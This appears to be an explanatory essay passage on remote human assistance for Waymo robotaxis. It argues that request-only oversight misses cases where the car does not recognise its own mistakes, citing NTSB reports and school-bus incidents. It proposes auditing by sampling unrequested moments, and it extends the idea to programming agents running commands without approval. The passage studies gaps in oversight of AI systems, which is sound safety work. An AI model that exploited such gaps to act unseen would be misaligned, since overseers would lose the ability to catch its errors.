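The most serious difference is that an AI system may not detect when it needs help. After a collision with a pedestrian in Santa Monica, a Waymo agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Software can easily detect a collision, but it is much harder for it to detect that it has misunderstood a scene, because nothing in its own interpretation indicates an error.

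People have the same weakness, but their colleagues can notice and step in. In the Massachusetts intensive care programme, the remote team seldom waited for the bedside staff to ask. Waymo's agents respond only to requests, so they can't help when a car makes a mistake without requesting help. The Austin school district reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and the NTSB has not said whether those cars requested help first.

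The number of requests is a poor measure of how much help a car needs. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but the cars may either need help less often or more often fail to recognise that they need it. The company also reports 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have in the same areas, which makes improvement the more likely explanation. However, serious crashes would not reveal most near misses. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

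A company could look for missing requests by taking a random sample of moments when its cars did not ask for help, showing the recordings to experienced human agents, and counting how often they would have wanted to step in. Developers of programming agents could do the same with commands that ran without approval.
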